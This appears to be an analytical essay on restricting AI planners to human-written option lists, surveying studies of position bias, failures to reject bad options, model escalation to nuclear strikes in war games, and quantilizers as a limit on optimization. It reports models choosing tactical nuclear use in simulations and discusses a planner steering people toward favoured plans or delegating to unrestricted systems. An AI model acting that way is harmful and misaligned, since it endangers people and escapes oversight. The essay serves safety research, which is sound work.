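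The AI could play an even smaller role by asking which residents the list ignores, pointing out that no entry involves moving people, or checking whether two entries are the same plan. These prompts still influence the list, and if they come from the planner, it can use them to push people towards the plans it favours. But the engineers have to think of the answers and work out the details, and they aren't looking for errors in the score while they do it.

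## How do current AI models choose from a list?

Current AI models usually find the best entry on a list when one is clearly better than the others. When several entries are reasonable, their order can determine which one a model chooses, and when every entry is bad, models often choose one anyway. In simulated international crises, some models have chosen nuclear strikes when these were on the list.

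A planner is only useful if it chooses plans on their merits. Shuffling the list and repeating the choice can remove much of the effect of order. The other two problems are harder to fix. Most of the tests involve products, exam questions or war games, so they are indirect evidence of how models choose between whole plans written by people.

### Does the order of the entries matter?

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test what affects AI shopping agents' choices (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

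All three models favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose it in the middle of the top row. A seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position still mattered when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page.

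The order of the options makes much less difference on exam questions than in shopping. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 98.8 per cent of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with the answers in their original order and 98.7 per cent with the answers reordered. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored almost the same both times. Position can matter more in a shop because several products are usually reasonable choices, whereas an exam question has one right answer.

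How much an option's position on the list affects the choice depends on the model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), another test of shopping agents, being listed first gave a product a strong advantage when prices were equal. For price-sensitive models, that advantage was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price, so a slightly cheaper product could offset it. For two models that were largely insensitive to price, it was worth more than 80 per cent.

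Some newer systems still show a strong order effect. "Decision models" give each entry on a list a probability instead of writing an answer, which makes them cheap and fast to run. They resemble the strict form of the AI proposal, in which the planner returns only the number of an entry. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three of these models 25,695 lists each, and every list contained five identical copies of a correct answer. A model with no preference for position would pick the first copy 20 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions picked it 76 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, and Liquid d1 picked it 97 to 98 per cent of the time. The third model, Jev, was less consistent and sometimes favoured the last copy.

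Picking the first of five identical answers does no harm. But in another of Munot's tests, only one entry was right. Moving it from first to tenth place lowered GPT-6 Luna Decisions' accuracy from 80 to 67 per cent and slightly raised the other two models' accuracy.

The most capable models seem to be less influenced by the order of the options. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose among candidate answers to questions about videos, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no preference for the first answer. It concludes that position bias is smaller in the strongest models but does not disappear.

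The order of the coastal agency's list would matter most when two plans, such as building a wall and keeping the beach, have nearly the same score. Whoever numbers the plans could then determine which one the model chooses.

### Early offers and long lists

The order in which options arrive can matter even more than their order on a page. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals and building work from other AI agents. When three identical businesses appeared in search results, the stronger models chose each about equally often. But when the businesses sent offers one after another, every model accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time. The third offer's share was often close to zero.

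The buyers often paid before comparing the offers, so the problem was more that they chose too early than that they judged the offers badly. An agency can avoid this by giving the planner the whole list at once. If it accepts plans from the public as they come in, it should set a closing date and withhold the entries from the planner until then. The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be more likely to compare offers before paying.

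Bansal and colleagues also gave the buyers longer lists of search results. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse. Longer lists also led to more conversations and more early offers from unsuitable businesses, so the length of the list was not the only cause.

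*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found a related problem in tests that didn't involve conversations. When given up to 160 candidates, most models' choices clustered near the front of the list, even when the candidates were numbered in reverse. So a long list can also make a planner choose less carefully.

### When every entry is wrong

A planner also has to recognize when it should reject every option on the list. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), an early test of this, gave models questions whose listed answers were all wrong. The models rejected the answers more often when the instructions did not require them to choose one.

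Newer models still have this problem. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions, told the models that there might be no valid option and set a penalty for choosing a wrong one. The models still chose a wrong answer 9.9 to 52.2 per cent of the time. Some did so even on questions they had reliably solved when the right answer was present, Gemini 3.0 Flash on 9.1 per cent of them and GPT-5-mini on 12.8 per cent.

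Munot's tests suggest that the result depends heavily on how plausible the wrong entries are. The table shows how often the three decision models chose "none of the above" when it was the only correct answer.

| Wrong entries on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools picked at random | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Text passages picked at random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
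| Text passages chosen to look relevant | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Human rights that a court might have found violated | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The last row covers 153 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which the court found no violation of any listed article. When the list did not include "none of the above", the models chose an article in these cases with an average confidence of 83 to 87 per cent.

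These cases are the closest to the agency's problem, because experts' plans for a coast will all look plausible, even if none is good enough. The comparison is a little harsh, since the court found a violation in 847 of the 1,000 cases in the full set. A model that expected a violation was therefore usually right. A planner that had mostly seen lists with an acceptable plan might make the same mistake. The agency could check by giving the planner some lists that contain only plans engineers know to be bad.

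Choosing the null option isn't always a sign of good judgement either. *RealFin* (2026), a test of financial questions with missing information, warns that a model can score well by avoiding a clear choice, even if it doesn't understand why the problem has no answer.

A model may also reject a list because the list lacks a useful option. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in scenarios about nuclear weapons. The arms-control questions offered only two options, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation instead. People who see a planner choose the null option should therefore check whether the list is missing an option before they conclude that the listed plans are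 bad.

### Extreme options in simulated crises

A planner may choose an extreme option if the list contains one. Simulated war games with fixed sets of actions show how often models do so. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models act for invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

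In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn they chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

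Eight of the 30 actions involved a concession, and no model ever chose one. Adding moderate options to a list therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner will choose them.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the simulation replaced it with all-out war to represent an accident. A real agency could also carry out the wrong option by mistake, which is another reason to leave catastrophic options off the list.

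GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its choices differed enormously between them.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Options | Nuclear weapons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Lead a country through a crisis | 30 | In 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Lead a country through a crisis | 30 | In every game |
| Touchent (2026) | Make the last move in a strategy game | 11 | In 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |
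| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an action in a crisis | 5 | In under 2% of responses |

Percentages for games and single responses can't be compared directly, because a game has many turns. The last two rows both concern single choices, but their setups differed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, that a strike would guarantee victory and that the enemy couldn't retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians. Jensen and colleagues used crisis scenarios written by experts and set no such goal.

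Language also changed some models' choices. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. If the list had gone no further than conventional attacks, no model could have launched such a strike in any language.

Jensen and colleagues' results look reassuring by comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses. But even a small risk adds up when a planner makes many choices. If the model had a 1.9 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use in each crisis, independently of the others, it would have about an even chance of doing so at least once in 36 crises.

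These studies don't show how often a model would choose a nuclear strike if it believed the decision was real. A model may choose differently in a game, and Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a strike. Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 became more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their questions left out actions such as asking for more information. Newer models have also been released since these studies and may behave differently.

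These studies are still a good reason not to rely on a planner to avoid an option nobody would want carried out. The coastal engineers might list "open the sea wall and abandon the town" to make their list look complete, expecting any sensible reader to ignore it. If an AI makes the choice, it is safer to list only plans the agency would accept.

### Shuffling, repeating and comparing in pairs

The simplest remedy for order effects is to tell the model to ignore position. Allouah and colleagues tried this, and it made little difference.

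Shuffling works better, but a single shuffle only randomises which plan benefits from its position. Suppose a planner with eight plans picks the first one listed 60 per cent of the time and the best one otherwise. If the best plan is always listed fifth, it is chosen only 40 per cent of the time. Repeating the choice in the same order and taking the most common answer would then make the planner choose the wrong plan more reliably.

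If the agency shuffles the list before every run, the best plan is listed first one time in eight, so its chance of winning a run is

$$0.4 + \frac{0.6}{8} = 0.475.$$

Each of the other plans has a 0.075 chance of being chosen. Over 40 runs, the best plan would be chosen about 19 times and each of the others about three times, so the agency would have a clear winner even though no single run was reliable.

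Jensen and colleagues' study shuffled the options before each of about 380,000 responses, and this seems to have worked well. In the crisis questions, which had five options, each position received between 16.5 and 22.7 per cent of the choices, close to the 20 per cent expected from a model without a preference for any position.

The models also often changed their choices when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An agency could require every run to agree before it accepts a risky entry. That rule would have blocked 78 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's nuclear choices, but it would not stop a model that makes the same bad choice every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

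Another method is to show the planner two plans at a time, once in each order. If it picks whichever plan is listed first both times, position decided the choice and the agency can count the result as a tie. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) used this method on 28 models choosing between hotels in New York. Five small or older models picked the first hotel listed in 88 to 100 per cent of the choices. The other 23 responded more to the hotels, although some still leaned towards one position.

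Eight plans form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 56 questions. Answering them requires little compute, but the results can be circular, with the wall preferred to the marsh, the marsh to the barrier and the barrier to the wall. Even if the planner picks the better plan every time, all the plans may be terrible, so it still needs to compare the winner with the null option.

These methods correct for position and chance, but they don't give the planner good priorities. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small model, averaged $393. Swapping the order of the hotels can't show which model chose better for a particular traveller.

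Shuffling also doesn't stop people from writing entries to appeal to the planner. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description and changed nothing else. In a quarter of their tests, this clearly increased the product's sales, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. A firm that wants to build the agency's barrier could do the same with its proposal. Rewriting all the entries in one style would help with this too, but it wouldn't remove false claims about what the barrier can do.

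The agency could also have the planner write down its criteria for a good plan before it sees the list. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models that reason step by step did better on questions about what people believe when the researchers removed the listed answers. With the answers in view, the models often searched for reasons to justify one of them. A planner would still need the list to make its choice, but officials could check that choice against its criteria.

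## How much of the benefit of advanced AI would be lost?

A capable planner can help people by finding an option that nobody had thought of, or by judging familiar options better than people do. A planner that has to choose from a list written by people can still judge those options, but it can't find new ones.

Limiting AI to options written by people would lose far more of the benefit in some decisions than in others. In mathematics, nearly all the recent benefit has come from AI finding things people had not, so the limit would have lost most of it. But people can check a proof before they use it, so they have little reason to restrict the search. For grants, medical treatments or sea walls, people usually know several reasonable options, and better judgment about which to choose could help a lot. It is less clear how much better than people AI is at making those choices today. AI forecasters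 roughly match professionals at predicting events, but there is weaker evidence that they can predict the effects of a particular action.

### Results that no list contained

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two grids grows with their size. The obvious way to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. Volker Strassen lowered this to about $n^{2.81}$ in 1969, and later researchers had reached about $n^{2.371}$ by 2024 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many of them expected the true exponent to be 2. OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4 in October, and the November proof shows that no method can have a lower exponent.

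On the same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of choosing quantities, such as how much water to take from each source, to get the best total within fixed limits. Earlier efficient algorithms could need more steps as the number of digits in the data grew, but the new one does not. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts counts it as an answer to one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI also disproved the other, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges always connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

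People could have listed the possible answers to the Hirsch question, since the conjecture had to be either true or false. According to Huiberts, researchers disagreed about it and most would not have bet either way. But they would have learned very little from a planner that picked "false" from a list of two, because the valuable part was the proof, which nobody had been able to write.

The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the Hirsch question in 2010 and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about overlapping sets. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI's November papers settled both. A planner restricted to the approaches that participants had suggested would have started from ideas that had not yet worked. It might have made one of them work by filling in the details, but then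 most of its search would have been over details that the list left open and so did not limit.

These results are better evidence of what AI can find than of how much money or welfare people would lose by limiting it to a list. Maier expects that the matrix result will not change practical computing. Huiberts thinks the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance, partly because the smallest counterexample apparently has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions.

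### Why mathematics needs a list least

A proof is unusual among the things an AI can produce because people can check it completely before they rely on it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Huiberts had not read the Hirsch proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

People also checked the October matrix multiplication method by proving it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and three other researchers extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. Within four weeks, Shpilka (2026) had written out the algorithm explicitly in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

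An AI can search through millions of possible proofs without much danger from extreme optimization, because it is scored on whether a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof, which is very close to what mathematicians want. The checker also catches errors before anyone builds on them. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that Lean had not checked, after somebody found a sign error.

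Somebody still has to read the statement the computer checked, to see whether it matches what people wanted. Maier points out that the Lean version of the matrix theorem leaves out division, which the paper's version allows. The difference is small here, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent in most cases. In other fields, the gap between what a test covers and what people want can be much wider. A program can pass every test its developers wrote and still delete files in a situation they didn't test. Nobody can test a sea wall against fifty years of weather before paying for it.

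### Predicting events about as well as professionals

For decisions that people can't check in advance, the main benefit of advanced AI that a list of human-written options preserves is better judgement. Forecasting contests measure part of this, because forecasters are given the possible outcomes and only have to estimate how likely they are.

AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 results of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won before. In August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places, De Neufville withdrew a year-old judgement that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

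A separate comparison, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), set a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so an agency would do better to consult a few good models than to average every model it can get.

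AI now forecasts about as well as professionals, so an organization with excellent forecasters would gain little accuracy by letting an AI judge its options. But few organizations have such forecasters, and Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI judgement is therefore probably most useful today for the many decisions that nobody would pay such a team to study.

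### Does a good forecaster know which option to choose?

Choosing between plans requires conditional forecasts. The coastal agency needs to know how much flood damage the town would suffer with the wall and how much with the marsh. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement, thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

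Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Towns that build high sea walls may well suffer more flood damage than towns that don't, because towns in dangerous places are more likely to build them. A forecaster could accurately predict more damage "if the town builds a wall" even though the wall reduces damage. The agency wants to know what the wall itself would change. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times, which is impossible with a real coast.

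A test on medical trials shows how far general forecasting skill can differ from knowledge of the options. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) used a collection of 7,207 registered trials and had language models predict results with and without being told the treatment. Hiding the treatment lowered a large model's skill score only from 0.570 to 0.462, so about four fifths of its skill came from other information in the trial's description. That information doesn't help a doctor choose between two drugs for the same patient.

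The remaining fifth seems to reflect some knowledge of the treatments. When the researchers swapped the two groups in the description, the large model reversed its prediction in 86 per cent of cases, and naming the wrong drug made its predictions worse than naming none. Naming the treatment barely improved smaller models' predictions. Nearly all the test results predated the end of the large model's training data, which may have included some of them.

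Policy experiments give similar results. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulated people with the real participants in two field trials, in Ghana and Sweden, that had raised COVID-19 vaccination. After training on a pilot of the trial, the models reproduced the vaccination rate in each group, but the paper warns that imitating observed behaviour isn't the same as predicting how people respond to an intervention. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants recovered the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments, though they could get the size wrong. Knowing the direction is enough to reject a harmful policy, but not to choose between two policies that both help.

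### Grants, research ideas and classrooms

Grant applications look ideal for an option list because people already write all the options. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), six fairly small models scored 2,267 applications to two British research funders. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two human reviewers, so the model was only slightly less useful than one more reviewer. It did much worse against members of the final panels, whose scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the model's and 0.38 with each other's.

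The test was somewhat unfair to the models, which had to run offline and saw only two sections of each application. It also measured agreement with experts, and nobody knows which rejected projects would have succeeded. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using such scores to identify the weakest applications or replace one reviewer, but consider the scores too weak to replace the final panel.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts and a language model which of two competing ideas from AI research papers had worked better in experiments. On 45 pairs, groups of five experts voting together were right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, was right 64.4 per cent of the time. This is a small sample,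 with 29 correct answers against 22, but the system was also right on 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6 per cent of pairs from unpublished projects.

Without the special training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time performed close to chance. The scoring slightly understated their ability, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas. Still, most of the improvement came from the training, which required thousands of past choices with known results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) similarly found that records of earlier experiments improved models' rankings of untested changes in all five research settings it examined. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using trained models of this kind to shorten a list of ideas before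 anyone runs the experiments. A coastal agency choosing a sea wall would not have thousands of past results on which to train such a model.

People can also judge better than the models. *Edustories* (2026) used teachers' case studies to test the same sort of question, how an attempt to deal with a classroom problem turned out. The best language model was right 58.0 per cent of the time, and the human experts ranged from 57.3 to 64.2 per cent. The experts were much better at recognizing which attempts would succeed in the long term, the result a planner should care about most.

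### Agents limited to actions people have taken

Machine learning's closest working equivalent to an option list is an agent that learns from records of past actions and may choose only actions like those recorded. Researchers introduced this limit because unrestricted agents kept choosing actions that nobody had tried.

Many agents estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ with a rule of the form

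$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Using the "max" assumes the agent will take the best-looking action next. If the records contain no example of an action, its value is a guess, so the optimizer's curse applies.

Suppose operators of a storm gate have used three of its ten settings in rising storms, with recorded benefits of 10, 11 and 12. Nobody has tried the other seven settings, each of which would yield 5. The agent's guesses for those seven are right on average but have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 6. The highest of the seven guesses will average about 13.1, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one exceeds 12. If one does, the agent picks an untried setting and gets 5 when it could have had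 12.

An agent that could experiment would try the setting, see the poor result and lower its guess, but one that learns only from records never gets that correction. The error also spreads, because the inflated value is used to estimate the value of every earlier situation that leads to this one.

Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup described the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). In one test with simulated robots, they used the same method to train two agents on the same records, which the first agent was producing as it learned. The second agent did much worse. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, uses a separate model to suggest actions similar to those in the records. The agent takes the suggestion with the highest estimated value, after at most a small adjustment. In their tests, the agent matched or beat the behaviour it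 had learned from.

An agent restricted this way can do better than any one person in the records. If one operator handles the start of a storm well and another handles the peak well, the agent can copy the first at the start and the second at the peak. But it won't discover a setting better than any the operators used.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records to train an AI agent to recommend when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients whose blood pressure had collapsed because of an infection. The agent could only recommend starting the drug or waiting, both of which doctors did regularly. Its rule would have given vasopressin to more patients (87 per cent, compared with the 31 per cent who received it) and usually earlier. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had about 19 per cent lower odds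 of dying in hospital. Doctors had not assigned treatment at random, so other differences between the patients may explain some of this. The jump from 31 to 87 per cent also shows that an AI limited to familiar actions can still recommend a policy very different from current practice.

Limiting an agent to options written by people may sacrifice no benefit if the agent can't experiment safely, because the excluded options are the ones whose value it is most likely to overestimate. The loss becomes large when the agent can easily try something new and a failure does little harm.

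### How the loss depends on the list

The loss can be worked through with the normal distribution used earlier, in which the average candidate plan has a value of 0 and the best of ten is worth 1.54 on average. Let people write ten plans with an average value of $\mu$. Suppose that people's judgements of the plans have a correlation of $r$ with the plans' true values, and the planner's have a correlation of $R$. The expected value of the chosen plan is then

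$$\mu + 1.54\,r \;\text{ if people choose, and }\; \mu + 1.54\,R \;\text{ if the planner chooses.}$$

An unrestricted planner that scores a million ordinary candidates with the same accuracy gets $4.86R$. The agreement between grant reviewers gives a rough estimate of $R$ for people. If two reviewers are equally accurate and make independent errors, a correlation of 0.24 between their scores implies a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.24} = 0.49$ between each reviewer's scores and true quality. The table uses 0.5 for people and an invented 0.8 for a much better AI judge.

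| Average value of the human plans | People choose from the list | Planner chooses from the list | Planner searches a million candidates | Share of the AI's benefit that the list keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.23 | 3.89 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 3.23 | 3.89 | 41% |
| 2.5 | 3.27 | 3.73 | 3.89 | 75% |

Limiting the AI to a human-written list loses 85 per cent of what it could add if the human plans are no better than average candidates, and a quarter if people already write excellent plans. The planner's better judgement adds 0.46 in every row, and perfect judgement would add only another 0.31. Raising the average quality of the plans by 1 would add more than either, so an agency might gain more by spending money on the people who write the list than on a more capable model.

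The share would fall to zero in every row if people judged as well as the planner does. It would also be lower if a few possible plans were vastly better than the rest.

The figures in the unrestricted column are based on mild, independent errors in the score. If the errors were rare and disastrous, as in the earlier example, the unrestricted planner would provide no benefit, so none would be lost by limiting it to a list. People who disagree about how much benefit is lost by using a list may therefore really disagree about how badly the proxy objective fails.

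### Why competition lengthens the list

A developer whose planner chooses from ten plans will sometimes lose customers to one whose planner searches freely, because customers can see a cheaper design or a faster answer right away but not a disaster that the shorter list prevented.

Competition does the most damage when somebody else pays for the failures. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 cost 100 and always scored highest, and the best list had six plans. Suppose the firm that runs the planner receives the full benefit of a good plan but pays only a tenth of the cost of a disaster, with its neighbours paying the rest. Its expected profit from a list of $n$ plans is

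$$0.999^n\, m_n - 10\,(1 - 0.999^n),$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the best of $n$ ordinary plans. This peaks at about 34 plans. Going from six plans to 34 raises the firm's expected gain from 1.20 to 1.69, but for everyone together the expected result falls from 0.66 to about −1.3. The firm would be acting sensibly by its own accounts, and a cautious rival that stayed at six would earn less.

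A firm can give its planner more freedom while the product still officially "chooses only from approved options". It can write vaguer entries, let the planner draft some of them, or have the planner choose every day instead of every year. A regulator who wanted to keep the limit would have to define how specific the entries must be, who may write them, and how often the planner may choose, as well as the number of entries.

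Some planners don't face this pressure. The coastal agency has no rival that will defend the same town by choosing from a longer list of plans, and its own residents suffer if its plan fails. But a trading firm could lose its business in a month if it kept to last year's strategies. If firms had to pay for the harm they cause, the firm in the example would go back to six plans, provided it could afford to pay for a disaster.

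### Which decisions suit a list?

A list of human-written options suits a decision best when people already have good options, can't check a new one before relying on it, and are under little pressure to act faster than their rivals.

| Kind of decision | Can people check a new option first? | Options people already have | How well a list suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and algorithms | Yes, often by computer | Poor for open problems | Badly, because it loses most of the benefit and adds little safety |
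| New drugs and materials | Yes, but tests are slow and costly | Poor | Badly for inventing candidates, better for choosing which to test |
| Established medical treatments | Partly, from past trials | Good | Well |
| Research grants | No, results take years | Good, because applicants write them | Well, if a human panel makes the final decision |
| Coastal defences | Only in part | Good, if several people write and revise them | Well |
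| Trading | Quickly, with small sums | Good at first, soon out of date | Badly, because rivals adapt |
| Emergencies without a known remedy | Rarely in time | Poor | Badly, though a free search is also dangerous |

Emergencies are the hardest case. In an outbreak of an unknown disease, every plan on the list might be inadequate, so strictly limiting the AI to that list could lead to many deaths. But officials would also have little time to examine an unfamiliar plan, and a mistake could kill just as many people.

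It may help to split such a decision into parts. An AI could search freely for vaccine candidates, since laboratories and trials can test them before doctors give them to the public. Officials could still write the options for closing schools or deciding who gets the first doses, since nobody can run a trial of those in time. Similarly, an AI could search for a concrete that resists salt water, since the coastal agency can test samples in a tank, while people write the options for where to build the wall.

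## Do other limits on optimization do the job better?

People can limit a planner's optimization without writing its options. They can have it pick at random from the better plans, search only a random sample of plans, or learn from rewards that cover only the next step. They can also have AI make predictions or proposals while people make the choice themselves.

None of these clearly beats a written list. The random methods give much the same guarantee as a short list, but they rely on hard-to-check assumptions about ordinary plans. The other methods can keep more of the benefit of advanced AI, but they need people to judge the AI's ideas well. A combination is probably better than any one of them, but the support for these methods is nearly all theoretical. The exception is one-step training, which researchers have tested on language models in small experiments.

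### Picking at random from the top tenth

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the results.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives every action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together hold a fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws one of them at random according to their probabilities. Suppose engineers would propose each of 1,000 coastal plans equally often, and the highest-scoring plan is an embankment that floods the neighbouring town. A maximizer always picks the embankment, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$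 draws from the top 100 plans and so picks it 1 per cent of the time.

Taylor's theorem covers any harm that the score leaves out. Let $P(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and $c(a)$ its hidden cost, which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction $q$ makes an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

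Drawing from the top tenth raises the expected hidden harm to at most ten times the ordinary level, and drawing from the top hundredth raises it to at most a hundred times that level. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the hidden harm is.

Choosing the best of $n$ options that people wrote gives a bound of the same form. The planner can choose action $a$ only if it is on the list, and if each entry is a draw from the base distribution, the chance of that is at most $nP(a)$. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $n$ times that of a single draw. A list of ten has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. For catastrophes, this is the earlier bound that adds up the entries' risks.

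The quantilizer gets slightly better plans for the same guarantee. Taylor proved that no other method reaches a higher expected score under the same cap on how much more likely any action can become. With perfect scores and the normal distribution used earlier, the top tenth of plans averages a value of 1.75, while the best of ten plans averages 1.54. At a cap of 1,000, the averages are 3.37 and 3.24. The list does worse because some lists of ten contain no very good plan.

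The coastal agency could get part of this advantage by asking its engineers for twenty plans and tossing a coin between the two that score highest. Doubling the list doubles the chance that a particular bad plan is on it, but the coin toss halves the chance that the planner takes it, so the cap stays at ten. The average value rises to 1.64, though the engineers have to write ten more plans.

### Where do the ordinary actions come from?

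These figures assume the quantilizer uses the true rate at which people would propose each plan. In practice, developers would probably train a model to imitate engineers and draw thousands of plans from it. If engineers would propose a disastrous plan once in a million times and the model does so once in a thousand, the guarantee applies to the model's rate, so it allows a thousand times the risk. A written list avoids this problem because the engineers supply the plans themselves.

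*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. It also asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from, and warns that people will be tempted to lower $q$ because doing so seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Lengthening an option list is tempting for the same reason, but it takes more work than changing $q$ because somebody has to write each extra plan.

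Repeated choices weaken both methods. With quantilization at $q = 0.1$, twenty choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as it was among people. Choosing from ten entries each year for twenty years also allows $10^{20}$ sequences. MIRI lists repeated games among quantilization's known weaknesses.

A quantilizer might also hand its work to a system without such limits. MIRI argues that this will be rare if people in the base distribution rarely do it. That was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, when many people delegate work to AI agents. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build its successors as quantilizers. A planner restricted to a written list can hand off its work this way only if an entry is vague enough to allow it, as "hire a contractor" might be.

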